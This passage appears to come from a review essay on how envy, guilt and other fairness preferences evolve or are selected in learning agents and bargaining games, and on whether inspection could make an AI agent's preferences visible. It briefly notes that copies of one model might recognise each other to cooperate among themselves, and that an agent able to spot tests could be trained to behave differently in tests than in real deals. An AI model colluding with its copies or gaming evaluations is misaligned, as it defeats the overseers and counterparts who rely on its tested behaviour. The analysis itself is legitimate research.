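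Complexity also limits a strategy called the secret handshake. An agent that uses it behaves like everyone else when it meets the existing population, but cooperates with its own kind. It can therefore invade any population that earns less than it could. Dekel, Ely and Yilankaya (2007), in *Evolution of Preferences*, use this argument to show that a stable outcome must be efficient when preferences are visible. DiGiovanni and colleagues reply that the handshake is more complex than a fixed action or ordinary utility maximisation, so a penalty on complexity can keep it out. This reply may be weaker for AI agents, because copies of the same model might recognise each other with little added complexity.

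### Faked preferences

Responders who are visibly envious get better offers, so a selfish responder has an incentive to fake envy. Huck and Oechssler gave this as a reason to doubt that agents can usually know each other's type.

Suppose some agents announce α = 4, and proposers who believe them offer 44.4 percent. A selfish agent that announces the same α gets the same offer, and it loses less if the proposer tests it with a lower offer. A selfish proposer keeps offering 44.4 percent until more than 55.6 percent of the agents announcing α = 4 are bluffing. Beyond that share, it earns more by offering almost nothing, even though the truly envious agents refuse.

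Until then, bluffers and envious agents get the same offers. Any proposer that tries lower offers gives bluffers an advantage, so their share tends to grow until the announcement is worthless. Envy can keep its value only if faking it is harder than having it.

### Selecting reward functions

Hughes and colleagues chose the envy and guilt weights for Cleanup and Harvest by hand and left open whether evolution would produce them. *Evolving Intrinsic Motivations for Altruistic Behavior* (Wang, Hughes and colleagues, 2018) took up that question by applying selection to the reward functions of 50 reinforcement-learning agents, which played the same games in groups of five.

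Each agent's reward was its apples minus any fines and fees, plus the output of a tiny neural network. The network's inputs were running totals of each player's recent earnings. Agents learned to play by ordinary reinforcement learning, while a slower process copied and randomly altered the reward networks.

When each agent had its own reward network and selection favoured agents with high individual earnings, the networks evolved to be selfish, as the theory of hidden preferences predicts for randomly matched agents. In Cleanup, the groups did no better than agents without a reward network, whose total reward fell to about zero. In Harvest, they did only moderately better.

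One change that restored cooperation was to group agents by how cooperatively they had recently behaved, so that those who often cleaned played with each other. This worked only when the agents also had reward networks. *The Dynamics of Policy Gradient in Social Dilemmas with Partner Selection* (2026), a more recent analysis of learning agents, similarly notes that cooperation usually depends on rules that bring cooperative agents together more often or for longer.

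For the other change, Wang and colleagues kept random matching but gave all five players the same reward network. They still selected the playing strategies by individual earnings, but selected the reward networks by the group's total earnings. These agents performed as well as both the grouped agents and agents with the inequity-averse reward that Hughes and colleagues had designed by hand.

The evolved rewards differed from the Fehr-Schmidt formula. In Cleanup, the network mostly rewarded agents when others earned something, which is closer to altruism than to inequity aversion. In Harvest, it had two large weights of opposite sign, which Wang and colleagues interpret as a more complex preference that kept others from picking too many apples. Earnings were very equal in Harvest but less so in Cleanup, even when the group did well.

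Selecting by group earnings would not produce fair bargaining, because in a dispute over a fixed sum, a 99/1 split gives the pair the same total as a 50/50 split. Selection would favour reward functions that avoid failed deals, including one that makes responders accept any offer. A developer who wants fair splits would have to select for something else, such as the earnings of the poorer side.

*Inclusive Fitness as a Key Step Towards More Advanced Social Behaviors* (2025) has the same limitation. It gives each agent a string of artificial genes and rewards it for others' earnings in proportion to how many genes they share. When two agents share three of four genes, cooperation becomes the best choice in a prisoner's dilemma. But an agent that values another's earnings three quarters as much as its own still keeps the whole sum in a dictator game.

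### Could inspection make an AI agent's preferences visible?

People can't directly inspect each other's preferences before they bargain, but a counterpart might be able to examine an AI agent's code or weights. This is easiest when the agent uses ordinary code to calculate the Fehr-Schmidt utility of each offer, because anyone who reads the code can see α and β. To rely on these values, the reader also has to know that the same version will do the bargaining and that its owner can't overrule it later.

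A preference inside a neural network is much harder to read. Wang and colleagues could examine their reward networks because each had only two hidden units, and even then the weights in the first layer were largely arbitrary. Fan and colleagues found an internal direction in a large language model that changed which offers the model accepted, but could not tell whether it was related to fairness.

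A counterpart could instead measure the agent's acceptance threshold by running a copy of it on thousands of trial offers and recording which ones it refuses. This doesn't require understanding the network. The trials would have to cover realistic stakes and wording, since both can shift a language model's threshold. They would fail if the agent could recognise a test, because its owner could then train it to refuse low offers in tests and accept them in real deals.

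Selection may favor envy again even if proposers can see α only some of the time. Suppose proposers offer exactly the acceptance threshold when they can see α and 10 percent when they can't. An agent with α = 1 gets a third when proposers see its α and nothing otherwise, because it rejects 10 percent. A selfish agent gets almost nothing when proposers see its α and 10 percent otherwise. The envious agent earns more on average if proposers can see α in more than about 23 percent of encounters.

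In Fehr and Schmidt's 1999 population, hiding the fairness weights hurts only the responders with α = 4, so only their owners gain by disclosing α. Once α is disclosed, those agents earn the most and spread.

Voluntary inspection favors guilt (β) much less than envy (α). Revealing guilt can raise an agent's earnings in a prisoner's dilemma, but in alternating-offers bargaining it leads the other side to demand more, so an agent's owner has a reason to disclose α and conceal β.
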